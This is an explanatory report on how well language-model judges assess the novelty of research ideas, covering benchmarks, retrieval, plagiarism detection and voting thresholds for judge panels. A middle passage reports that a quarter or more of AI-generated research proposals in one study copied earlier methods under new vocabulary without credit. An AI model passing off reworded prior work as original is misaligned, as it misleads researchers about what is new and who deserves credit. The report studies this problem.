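Schopf and Färber devised their five-point novelty scale for RINoBench, a benchmark that evaluates a judge's arguments separately from its verdict. They began with 6,410 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when the conference still published novelty scores. They discarded papers whose scores differed by more than one point, averaged each remaining paper's scores, and sorted the averages into five levels. A further quality filter left 1,381 ideas. Each comes with an average of about 25 related papers and a justification that a language model compiled from the reviewers' comments.

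Seven models then judged 277 of these ideas. Each model received the scale, the idea and the related papers, and wrote a short justification and a score. Another model, GPT-4.1, compared the justifications with the reviewers' arguments. By its count, the judges covered 85–90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75–86% of their points about what was new. At most about 4% of the judges' arguments lacked support in the idea or the related papers.

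Their scores were much worse. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly gave a 1. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. This measure weights all five levels equally, so it penalizes a model that avoids the extremes. Even so, picking a level at random would score about 18.5.

The judges' justifications were more likely to include the reviewers' points because they were long, often with as many extra points as the reviewers had made in total. The scores are also an imperfect standard, because the reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together. A model that judged novelty alone could differ from them for good reasons.

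The gap remained in newer models. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none had a macro-F1 above 17.1. One example was a proposal to use neural networks to learn Green's functions, a tool for solving differential equations. The experts rated it 1 because others had already done this. Opus 4.5 likewise wrote that the core components were "well-established in the literature", but it called their combination "somewhat novel" and rated the idea 3. In another case, the experts gave a 5 for a new theoretical link. Opus 4.5 wrote that earlier work did not explicitly make that link, described the idea as an incremental advance, and rated it 4.

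In both cases the model found the relevant facts but weighed them differently from the experts. Finding overlaps and differences mostly requires reading, but the score also depends on how much each difference counts, and the scale leaves that partly to the judge. The preference for middle scores may also help explain why small changes in wording can reverse so many yes-or-no verdicts. If a model rates most ideas as moderately novel, most of them lie close to its cutoff, so a slight shift in the cutoff changes many verdicts.

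### Reading the verdict from inside the model

Schopf and colleagues suspect that a model's internal state contains a better verdict than the one it writes. In August 2026 they published a three-step method intended to recover it.

1. The model compares the idea with the related papers and reasons about its novelty. The prompt describes the five levels in words and leaves out the numbers, so that the model does not settle on a number early.
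2. The program stops the model at the end of its reasoning and copies its hidden state, the list of numbers h that the last layer has computed at that point. A simple classifier gives each level c a score, w(c) · h + b(c), and picks the level with the highest score. It has learned the weights w(c) and b(c) from ideas whose levels are known.
3. The program adds the description of the chosen level to the model's text, and the model continues from there and writes a justification to match.

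The method trains only the small classifier and leaves the language model unchanged. On nine open models, it achieved macro-F1 scores between 20.0 and 25.2, an average relative improvement of 22.3% over the best competing method for each model. One competing method, asking for step-by-step reasoning, slightly helped models without built-in reasoning and had mixed effects on the others.

The improvement is real but small, and the scores are still not far above the 18.5 expected from random choice. The average distance from the experts' scores stayed at 1.0 to 1.1 levels. The new verdicts include more 1s and 5s, some of which are right, but a wrong 1 or 5 is further off than a wrong 3. The test set contains only 15 ideas at level 1. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, as few as three correct answers at that level could account for more than five points of its macro-F1 of 24.4.

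It is also uncertain how much of the improvement in the verdict comes from the reasoning. The classifier learned from 1,104 labelled ideas, while the prompted models were given at most a few examples. The labels don't fully explain the improvement, because fine-tuning the models on labelled ideas helped less. But when Schopf and colleagues used the hidden state at the first word of the reasoning, the average over the nine models was already about 20.0, and using the last word raised it by about two points, to 22.3.

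Few panels could use the method in its current form. It requires access to hidden states, which companies do not provide for closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. It also requires a large set of findings with trusted novelty labels, which exists only for a few conferences with public reviews.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (October 2026) ran three GPT-5.6 models on the 277 RINoBench test ideas while choosing a judge for the experiments in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They tested each model with no reasoning and with a medium amount.

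| Judge | Reasoning | Exact matches | Macro-F1 | Mean error (levels) | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | 32.5% | 17.9 | 0.874 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium | 31.8% | 23.4 | 0.924 | 0.166 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | none | 32.5% | 18.8 | 0.881 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | medium | 33.6% | 21.1 | 0.884 | 0.209 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 32.1% | 18.7 | 0.874 | 0.213 |
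| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | 31.8% | 17.3 | 0.888 | 0.210 |

A program that always answered 3 would match the experts on 31.4% of the ideas, with a mean error of 0.863. None of the six configurations has a smaller error, and the one that matches the experts most often does so on only six more ideas than that program. The positive correlations show that the models' scores, unlike a constant answer, weakly track which ideas are more novel.

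Reasoning raised macro-F1 for Luna and Terra and lowered it for Sol. Luna gained the most, 5.5 points, but its correlation with the experts did not change and its mean error grew. Reasoning seems to have spread Luna's scores more widely over the five levels without improving its ranking of the ideas. Macro-F1 alone would therefore overstate how much reasoning improved Luna as a judge.

### One prompt for several judges

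Judges on a panel respond differently to the same prompt wording. If Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 formed a panel for generated ideas, removing the warnings from the reference prompt would make two of them more accurate and the third less accurate. The majority verdict might barely change, and a developer who checked only that verdict would not notice that the individual judges had changed. Judges given the reference prompt also apply very different standards. A "not novel" vote from GPT-5.4 means little because it rejected more than half of the novel human ideas, while the same vote from Opus 4.6 is much more informative.

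Each judge therefore needs its own test, with the exact prompt that the panel will use and on generated findings like those it will judge. The human check in *CreativityPrism* instead tested the novelty verdicts of the panel as a whole. For each judge, the share of novel findings that it calls novel and the share of old findings that it calls novel are together more useful than a single accuracy score. If one judge is far stricter than the rest, the developer can adjust its instructions, provided that the definition of novelty stays the same for all judges.

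The test also has to be repeated for each new version of a model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are versions of the same model, but the sentence about reviewers changed the accuracy of one by 6 points and the other by 53.

Without labels, a developer can give each judge two reasonable versions of the prompt and measure the share of verdicts that change. The judge's error rate with the worse version is at least half that share. A judge that changes its verdict on half of the findings is wrong at least a quarter of the time with one of the prompts, so it is a poor choice for a panel. Consistent verdicts are much weaker evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that called every finding novel would never change its verdict.

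## What should the judges be shown, and does a literature search help?

Even a well-instructed judge can compare a finding only with earlier work that it learned about in training or can read. A developer can rely on the judge's training, paste a fixed list of known work into the prompt, add abstracts retrieved by a program, or give the judge a search tool. Each option leaves different gaps in the earlier work available for comparison.

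| What the judge has | When it works best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory | the earlier work is well known | anything after its training cutoff, and obscure work it has read but does not recall |
| A fixed list | somebody has already collected the known solutions | everything that is not on the list |
| Retrieved abstracts | the finding and the earlier paper use similar terms | the same result under other terminology, and results that the abstract leaves out |
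| Open-ended search | the finding is specific enough to look up | work that the search engine does not index or the judge's queries do not reach |

A model remembers nothing published after its training cutoff, and its memory of earlier work is patchy. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 how few parity checks a certain kind of error-correcting code can have. GPT-5 proved a lower bound, and the researchers found a construction that matched it. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the proof GPT-5 had given them. A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro about the same question turned up Alon's paper. A model can evidently reproduce a published argument without connecting it to its source, and a judge that relies on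 memory may fail to make the connection too.

A fixed list is easier to inspect but rarely complete. GPT-4.1's solution to 13⁴ − 11⁴ looked new when compared with two known solutions, but would not have if the list had contained four. Retrieved abstracts cover more of the literature, but they would not have included the earlier solution to Erdős problem 1089, which was an offhand remark in the body of a paper.

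### The same idea under another name

Language models are good at rewording, so they can easily present an old idea in new vocabulary. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts rated each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

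After these checks, 12 documents (24%) still scored 4 or 5. Seven matched the method of one or two earlier papers step by step, and five had taken much of their method from two or three papers without credit. Including the cases in which the earlier authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Telling people to presume plagiarism may make them see too much of it, and the earlier authors lowered four scores by two points or more. But the experts had limited time, so they may also have missed some sources.

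One proposal described a way to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had already described the method, calling the same object a weighted adjacency matrix, and its authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had rated the proposal for novelty without noticing the overlap. They had not been told to look for a source, which suggests that even experts work differently when asked whether an idea is novel than when asked where it has appeared before.

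Gupta and Pruthi then tested automated detection. GPT-4o wrote disguised versions of 480 papers, and two models tried to recognise them as copies.

| What the judge had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. If they recognised a retrieved source as often as one they were given, the search must have found it for about 58% of the papers with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have scored better from memory only because it wrote the disguises. The test also includes no new ideas, so it cannot measure how often a judge would wrongly call a new idea a copy. Each disguised version came from a single paper, which should make its source easier to find than the sources of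 a proposal that mixes several.

### Two systems that search before they judge

In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the search itself with their four-step Idea Novelty Checker.

1. **Retrieval.** A language model turns the idea into keywords and possible titles and sends them to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. A second search uses the text of the whole idea to find similar passages. If the idea grew out of particular papers, the system adds related ones.
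2. **First ranking.** An embedding model compares the idea with every candidate paper, and the program keeps the closest 100.
3. **Second ranking.** A language model reorders these papers by how well they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match on all four come first, and the top ten go to the judge.
4. **Verdict.** The judge reads the idea, the ten papers and 15 examples that experts have labelled, and then answers "novel" or "not novel" with reasons that refer to the papers.

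The experts were two of the paper's authors. In the first round of labelling they sometimes relied on papers they knew that were not on the list, so in the second round they used only the listed papers. Under their definition, an idea is novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combines these in a unique way or applies them to a new field. This is a low bar, similar to the criteria in CreativeMath.

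The AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, searches in a loop instead. A model writes a query, reads the results from Semantic Scholar, and then either decides whether the idea is novel or writes another query, up to a set number of rounds. This lets the model follow up on what it finds, but the search depends on guessing the right keywords, and the model may have to compare the idea with more than 100 papers at once. Shahid and colleagues also cite an independent evaluation in which the system classified micro-batching, a well-established way of training neural networks, as novel.

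In the original test, the Idea Novelty Checker agreed with the experts on 81% of 32 ideas, AI Researcher's prompt on 78%, and the AI Scientist's prompt on 47%. Every prompt received the same ten papers, so the test compared instructions and examples, not search methods. Shahid and colleagues report about 13% higher agreement than AI Researcher, but this figure refers to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0.59 against 0.52). The checker matched the experts on one more idea than AI Researcher did, 26 against 25. The people who labelled the test ideas had also labelled the examples in the checker's prompt, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an advantage.

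A second experiment tested the search on 58 ideas that were not novel, most of them from existing papers. The full system rejected 52. When Shahid and colleagues replaced the second ranking with one based on general relevance, the system rejected only eight ideas. On average, about eight of the ten papers stayed the same, so one or two papers can apparently decide the verdict. But a checker that rejected every idea would have scored 100% on this test, so the experiment doesn't measure how many novel ideas the full system would reject.

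### The 2026 retest

Sternlicht and colleagues ran both systems with newer models on the ideas from their prompt study. The table shows the results for the human-versus-generated set, which has 154 ideas of each kind. The numbers of "novel" verdicts are those that correspond to the published scores. Macro-F1 is again on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Model | Human ideas judged novel | Generated ideas judged novel | Macro-F1 | Cost |
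|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea Novelty Checker | Opus 4.6 | 139 | 89 | 64.2 | $30.66 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 142 | 117 | 52.6 | $31.10 |
| AI Scientist | Opus 4.6 | 139 | 54 | 77.2 | $82.05 |
| AI Scientist | GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 | 48.1 | $28.41 |
| Prompt only, low effort | Opus 4.6 | 111 | 1 | 85.4 | $2.59 |
| Prompt only, low effort | GPT-5.4 | 88 | 3 | 76.6 | $4.77 |

The judges in the last two rows were given no literature and were the cheapest in the study. Across both sets of ideas, they scored 8 to 29 points higher than the dedicated systems using the same model, at as little as 1/32 of the cost.

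Part of this gap comes from a difference in standards. The Idea Novelty Checker accepted more than half of the generated ideas, as expected, since its definition of novelty requires only one difference from the retrieved papers. The labels reflect a stricter standard, what reviewers at a leading conference found original. A lenient definition does not explain the AI Scientist's results, though. The AI Scientist rejected 131 of the 154 human ideas with GPT-5.4 and 15 with Opus 4.6.

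The team also tried a simpler kind of retrieval. Opus 4.6 listed up to three contributions of each idea and wrote five search queries, and the judge received the best-matching abstract for each query. In pointwise judging on this set, the abstracts changed the six judges' scores by between −2.0 and +5.2 points, and only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gained about 6 points each on the human-only set. Opus 4.5 improved the most in pairwise judging, from 63% to 79% on the human-versus-generated pairs, partly because it declared ties less often. The scores of Opus 4.6, the best judge without retrieval, barely changed in either format. When other models generated the less novel ideas, retrieval sometimes made the verdicts significantly worse.

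To test whether five abstracts were too few, Sternlicht and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six judges, a very high reasoning setting and a web search tool with unlimited searches. It scored 78, which was 11 points behind Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and about level with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, at ten times the cost. Each judge made one call per idea in this comparison. Opus 4.6 had scored 90 with a single call and no papers.

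This result makes weak retrieval a less likely explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of searching, because the team did not report GPT-5.6 Sol's score without the tool. The search was also limited to papers from before March 2025 on arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. That cutoff, about six months before the conference deadline, kept the judge from finding the paper it was judging, but it also excluded work from those six months that the conference reviewers could have known.

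### How retrieved papers mislead a judge

A small change in the total score can hide many changed verdicts. When GPT-5.4 judged the human-versus-generated set pointwise, showing it the five abstracts turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Its score still rose slightly, so the abstracts must also have corrected about 25 wrong verdicts. Retrieval therefore changed roughly 47 of the 308 verdicts, for a net gain of three.

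Sternlicht and colleagues read ten of the 22 cases, choosing ones in which all three calls were right without the papers and wrong with them. In five of these, GPT-5.4 had rejected an idea that reviewers considered original. One idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without the papers, GPT-5.4 noted that the two measures were not new but credited the idea as "a genuinely new synthesis". When the search returned one paper on each measure, GPT-5.4 dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two. In another case, a single paper on a similar problem led GPT-5.4 to treat the rest of the idea as incremental.

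In the other five cases, the verdict changed in the opposite direction, from not novel to novel. One was ChemoSense, a generated idea for learning representations of taste and smell from images, language, audio and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 had rejected it from memory as "a broad composition of known components". The retrieved papers covered smell, taste and recipes separately, but none covered the whole idea, so GPT-5.4 now called it novel. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 passed eight generated ideas with retrieval and none without it.

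The same kind of evidence, a separate paper for each component, led to opposite mistakes in the two examples. The retrieval prompt probably contributed to the second mistake, because it has the judge assess novelty "in relation to the provided related work", and five abstracts are a small part of the literature. Telling the judge that the list is incomplete and that it can also use its own knowledge might help, but the study did not test this.

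### What searching has settled in mathematics

Searching has a much better record on the Erdős problems, although an early result was misreported. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) quotes the post, which Weil later deleted. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" in reply. GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Bloom did not know about.

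As a literature search, the work was impressive. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe it in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution in spite of the label. Three of the problems show why ordinary searches had failed:

- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with many other problems and about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer.
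- The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. It proves a more general theorem about a different class of functions, in different vocabulary.
- The solution to problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results. They could check every solution by reading the cited paper.

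People repeatedly announced old results as new when they hadn't searched the literature enough. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof for Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price believed was the first of its kind. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia had already found that solution during the December run on 700 problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that for most of the earlier AI solutions, someone had later found a solution in the literature.

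This experience led researchers to sort AI solutions by their relation to earlier work. Feng and colleagues divided Aletheia's 13 meaningful results into four groups:

- two full solutions with no known precedent;
- three problems for which it was apparently the first to solve one part;
- three rediscoveries, where people found the earlier solution afterwards;
- five problems for which Aletheia itself pointed to a published solution.

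The community register makes similar distinctions on a larger scale. *From Solvers to Research* counts 37 results that built on literature known beforehand and 77 AI-assisted literature searches, separately from the results with no precedent known at the start. Other collections also need rechecking against the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of open research problems, removed a group theory problem after a second review found its answer in the literature.

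Search probably works better here because the question is more exact. A mathematician can check whether a paper solves problem 515. A generated research idea may be unoriginal even though no single paper contains it, as with ChemoSense, so a search for its source can fail even when an expert would reject the idea at once. The labels in Sternlicht and colleagues' study also depend on what impressed reviewers, which can't be found by searching the literature.

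A failed literature search is stronger evidence of novelty for a famous problem than for an obscure one. Bloom and Tao have begun posting unsuccessful AI searches on the problem website, and Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. But as *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, many of the problems that AI solved had been obscure until the website popularised them, and their solutions were simple modifications of known techniques. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had solved such problems years ago and never published the result. That is much less likely for the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from 1946 that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

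### One search for the whole panel

Searching once and giving every judge the same results takes the least work, but the results then have the same gaps for every judge. Suppose the search finds the decisive earlier paper for 70% of old findings, and no judge recognises an old finding without that paper. The panel will then pass at least 30% of old findings as novel, however many judges it has. Many of these verdicts will be unanimous, so a strict voting threshold would not catch them.

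Separate searches can narrow this gap. If three judges each had an independent 70% chance of finding the paper, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Real searches often use the same search engine and the finding's own terminology, so they are not independent and the improvement would be smaller. Assigning the judges different databases is more useful, as is having one judge search for the exact statement and another for a description that avoids the finding's vocabulary.

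If each judge searches separately, one may find a paper that already contains the finding while the other two miss it, and the finding passes 2–1. The developer can avoid this by collecting the papers from all the searches and showing them to every judge before the vote. However, a longer list makes it more likely that judges will find the parts of a finding in different papers and wrongly dismiss a new combination of them. A judge that considers a finding already known should therefore have to name the paper that contains it and say where, so that a person can check the passage.

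## How many judges should have to agree?

The developer has to decide how many "novel" votes a finding needs. The usual argument for a majority comes from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then, among groups with an odd number of members, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of nine is right 90% of the time.

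Independence is a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret cannot influence one another, but they still err together if they have all seen the same misleading evidence. LLM judges answer in separate calls, but they often read the same abstracts and have trained on much of the same text. The simplest model of a panel leaves out these common causes. It assumes that once we know whether a finding is novel, one judge's vote doesn't help us predict the others'. LLMs share many of their mistakes, so real panels usually gain less from voting than this model predicts.

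The theorem also requires competent judges. In the version that fits novelty judging, each judge must be right more than half the time on novel findings and more than half the time on familiar ones, not just on average across both.

### Three judges and three thresholds

A judge therefore needs two figures: the share s of novel findings that it passes and the share f of familiar findings that it passes. Suppose k judges each pass a finding with probability q, independently. One particular pattern of j "novel" votes and k − j "not novel" votes has probability qʲ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, and there are C(k, j) such patterns. The probability of at least t "novel" votes is the sum over all the counts that reach the threshold:

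P(at least t of k) = Σ C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j from t to k.

Setting q = s gives the panel's pass rate for novel findings, and q = f gives its pass rate for familiar ones.

For a majority of three judges, the formula reduces to 3q²(1 − q) + q³. If each judge passes 80% of novel findings (q = 0.8) and 30% of familiar ones (q = 0.3), the majority passes 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896 of the novel findings and 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216 of the familiar ones.

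| Rule | Novel findings passed | Familiar findings passed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80% | 30% |
| Any one vote of three | 99.2% | 65.7% |
| Two of three (majority) | 89.6% | 21.6% |
| Three of three (unanimity) | 51.2% | 2.7% |

A majority vote produces fewer false positives and misses fewer novel findings than a single judge, which is the effect Condorcet described. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false positives but misses nearly half of the novel findings, while requiring only one vote does roughly the reverse.

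### What the base rate does to these figures

The pass rates don't tell a reader how likely a "novel" verdict is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that really are novel. If it is 10%, then 1,000 candidates contain 100 novel findings and 900 familiar ones, and the same rules give these counts:

| Rule | Novel, passed | Familiar, passed | Novel, missed | Share of "novel" verdicts that are right |
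|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80 | 270 | 20 | 23% |
| Any one vote of three | 99 | 591 | 1 | 14% |
| Majority | 90 | 194 | 10 | 32% |
| Unanimity | 51 | 24 | 49 | 68% |

The majority vote rejects 78% of familiar findings, but two thirds of the findings it labels "novel" are still familiar. Familiar findings are nine times as common as novel ones, so the 22% that pass outnumber the novel findings that pass, even though the panel recognizes a high proportion of novel findings.

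Base rates vary widely in practice. Five of the 13 meaningful results (38%) that Feng and colleagues took from Aletheia's work on the Erdős problems seemed novel. At that base rate, 72% of the majority's "novel" verdicts would be right. The professor in Sternlicht and colleagues' study found no novel idea among 30 generated ones. If a system produces nothing new, every "novel" verdict on its output is false under any threshold. A developer who moves a panel from one system to another therefore can't assume that its verdicts will be as trustworthy as before.

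### When a majority does harm

Now suppose that each judge passes 60% of familiar findings and still passes 80% of novel ones. A majority vote of three judges passes 64.8% of the familiar findings, so false positives among the 1,000 candidates rise from 540 with one judge to 583 with three. Further judges add more false positives, as the last row below shows.

| Passed by one judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
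|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

A majority vote corrects an error made by only one judge. But when the judges share a bias, the outvoted judge is more often right than wrong. For 43% of the familiar findings in this example, a lone judge correctly votes to reject and is outvoted, while for 29% a lone judge wrongly votes to pass and is outvoted.

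An ordinary accuracy test could hide the problem. On a test set with equal numbers of novel and familiar findings, each of these judges would be 60% accurate, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's condition. But a very large panel of them would pass almost everything, so its accuracy on that set would be about 50%.

The judges' votes are still informative because the judges pass novel findings more often than familiar ones. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) requires no more than this of a committee member, and its results even cover members who are wrong more often than right. The remedy is to require more votes. If seven of nine such judges have to vote "novel", the panel passes 74% of novel findings and 23% of familiar ones.

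In practice, judges can share a strong leaning towards accepting. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments and rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. A simple majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four "invalid" votes were enough to block a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Requiring even fewer votes would block more invalid comments but also more valid ones, and no threshold could catch every invalid comment, because about a quarter of them got past all 14 judges. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes worked best.

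Those judges were assessing correctness, and judges assessing novelty can lean the other way. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 with the reference prompt passed 45% of the novel human ideas and none of the generated ones. A majority of three independent judges like it would pass only 43% of novel ideas, whereas accepting any one vote would pass more than 80%. So a developer who requires more votes as a precaution, without knowing which way the judges lean, may make the panel worse.

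### What a 2–1 vote is worth

In the running example, where 30% of familiar findings pass and the base rate is 10%, a 3–0 vote for "novel" is much stronger evidence of novelty than a 2–1 vote.

| "Novel" votes | Novel findings | Familiar findings | Share that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 24 | 68% |
| 2 | 38 | 170 | 18% |
| 1 | 10 | 397 | 2% |
| 0 | 1 | 309 | 0.3% |

Bayes' rule gives the same shares without counting. The odds that a finding is novel start at 1 to 9. Each "novel" vote multiplies them by s/f, here 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, and each "not novel" vote multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), here 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. After a 2–1 vote for "novel", the odds are 0.23 to 1, a probability of 18%.

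*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence. These labels fit if half of the candidates are novel, since a 2–1 vote for "novel" would then be right 67% of the time and a 3–0 vote 95%. If only 10% are novel, more than four in five 2–1 votes for "novel" would be wrong.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) condenses the split into one number, vote entropy, which is zero when the judges agree and highest when they divide evenly. Entropy helps decide which items a person should look at first, but it ignores the direction of the vote. A 3–0 vote and a 0–3 vote both have zero entropy, although in the example the first is wrong about a third of the time and the second almost never. A developer should therefore publish the vote counts, since the right threshold depends on the reader's base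 rate and tolerance for error.

The panel's make-up also shows most clearly in close votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested a panel of seven judges and found that most errors in close votes were false rejections, probably because strict, less accurate judges outnumbered lenient ones.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

In the same table, lowering the threshold from three votes to two adds 38 novel findings and 170 familiar ones, or 4.4 false positives for each novel finding gained. Lowering it to one vote adds another 10 novel findings and 397 familiar ones, about 41 for each. So a majority is the best rule if missing a novel finding is about as bad as 4.4 to 41 false positives. If missing one is less bad than that, unanimity is better, and if it is worse, one vote should be enough.

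If experts will check the filter's output anyway, a false positive only wastes their time. At ten minutes per finding, an expert would need 35 hours to check the 208 or so findings with exactly two votes, and would find 38 novel ones. Many research groups would accept that much work. But a developer who publishes the number of "novel" verdicts as a measure of a system's inventiveness would report 284 novel findings by majority vote, when there are only 100. Requiring unanimity would give 75, which is closer, although 24 of those are not novel and 49 novel findings are missing.

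Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the general rule. For equally good judges, let p be the base rate and c the cost of missing a novel finding divided by the cost of a false positive. The best threshold is the smallest whole number t that satisfies

t ≥ [ln((1 − p)/(cp)) + k ln((1 − f)/(1 − s))] / ln[s(1 − f)/(f(1 − s))].

With the example's figures and equal costs (c = 1), the right-hand side is 2.67, so all three judges must agree. With c = 10, it falls to 1.64, and two votes are enough. If the costs are equal, a majority vote of these three judges is the best rule when between 33% and 82% of candidates are novel. If fewer than 5% are novel, even a unanimous "novel" verdict is more likely wrong than right.

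These ranges are wide, so rough estimates of p and c are often enough. CreativeMath's majority rule for novelty would be reasonable for many values of p and c, but Ye and colleagues did not measure the error rates needed to determine whether it was.

### Ties, abstentions and lost votes

An even-sized panel can tie, and choosing how to count ties amounts to choosing a threshold. With four judges like those in the example, counting a 2–2 tie as "novel" passes 97% of novel findings and 35% of familiar ones, while counting it as "not novel" passes 82% of novel findings and 8% of familiar ones. Counting ties as "novel" therefore adds 238 false positives among the 900 familiar findings. At a base rate of 10%, only 6% of the tied findings are novel, so "not novel" is the better default unless missing a novel finding is more than about 15 times as bad as a false positive.

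Two judges tie often enough to matter. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a question-answering test, uses three models to judge individual assertions, and every pair of them disagreed on at least 11.1% of items. A third judge breaks these ties, but the verdict then depends on how strict that judge is. The three models' pass rates ranged from 41.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

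If one vote is missing from a three-judge panel and the rule still requires two "novel" votes, the missing vote in effect counts as "not novel". The remaining judges must both vote "novel", and the panel passes only 64% of novel findings and 9% of familiar ones. If one "novel" vote from the remaining two is enough, the panel passes 96% of novel findings and 51% of familiar ones. Neither rule resembles the original majority, so the simplest solution is to call the missing judge again or use a substitute with known pass rates.

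In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing at first. Their majority rule required eight "valid" votes out of 14, so each missing vote counted against the comment. After they recovered most of the missing verdicts by matching near-identical text and labels, the largest error in the panel's estimate of a model's quality fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points. When all 14 votes are present, requiring 11 "valid" votes is the same as blocking any comment with at least four "invalid" votes. When a vote is missing, it counts as a rejection under the first rule and an acceptance under the second.

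Deliberate abstention is different from a failed call. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich count an abstention as half a vote for each side. Treating an "unclear" verdict on novelty this way may lose information, since a judge might answer "unclear" more often when it partly recalls an earlier paper. A developer with labelled findings can measure how often each judge answers "unclear" for novel findings and for familiar ones. As with any other vote, the developer can then multiply the odds that a finding is novel by the first rate divided by the second.

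A majority vote can overrule a judge who finds the evidence unclear or conflicting. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) let a panel of three fact-checking judges report that the evidence was conflicting. Under majority voting, the panel recognised 77% of the conflicting cases and decided 78% of the clear ones correctly. When a single "conflicting" vote was enough, it recognised 89% of the conflicting cases but decided only 67% of the clear ones correctly. In judging novelty, a single "unclear" vote could send the finding to a person without deciding the verdict.

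### Giving better judges more weight

Equal votes make sense for equally good judges. When independent judges differ in accuracy, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) proved in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that a judge that is right with probability r on both kinds of finding should have a vote with weight ln(r/(1 − r)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker judges together have a weight of 1.69, so they should not overrule the stronger one. An equal vote among the three would be right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best judge alone.

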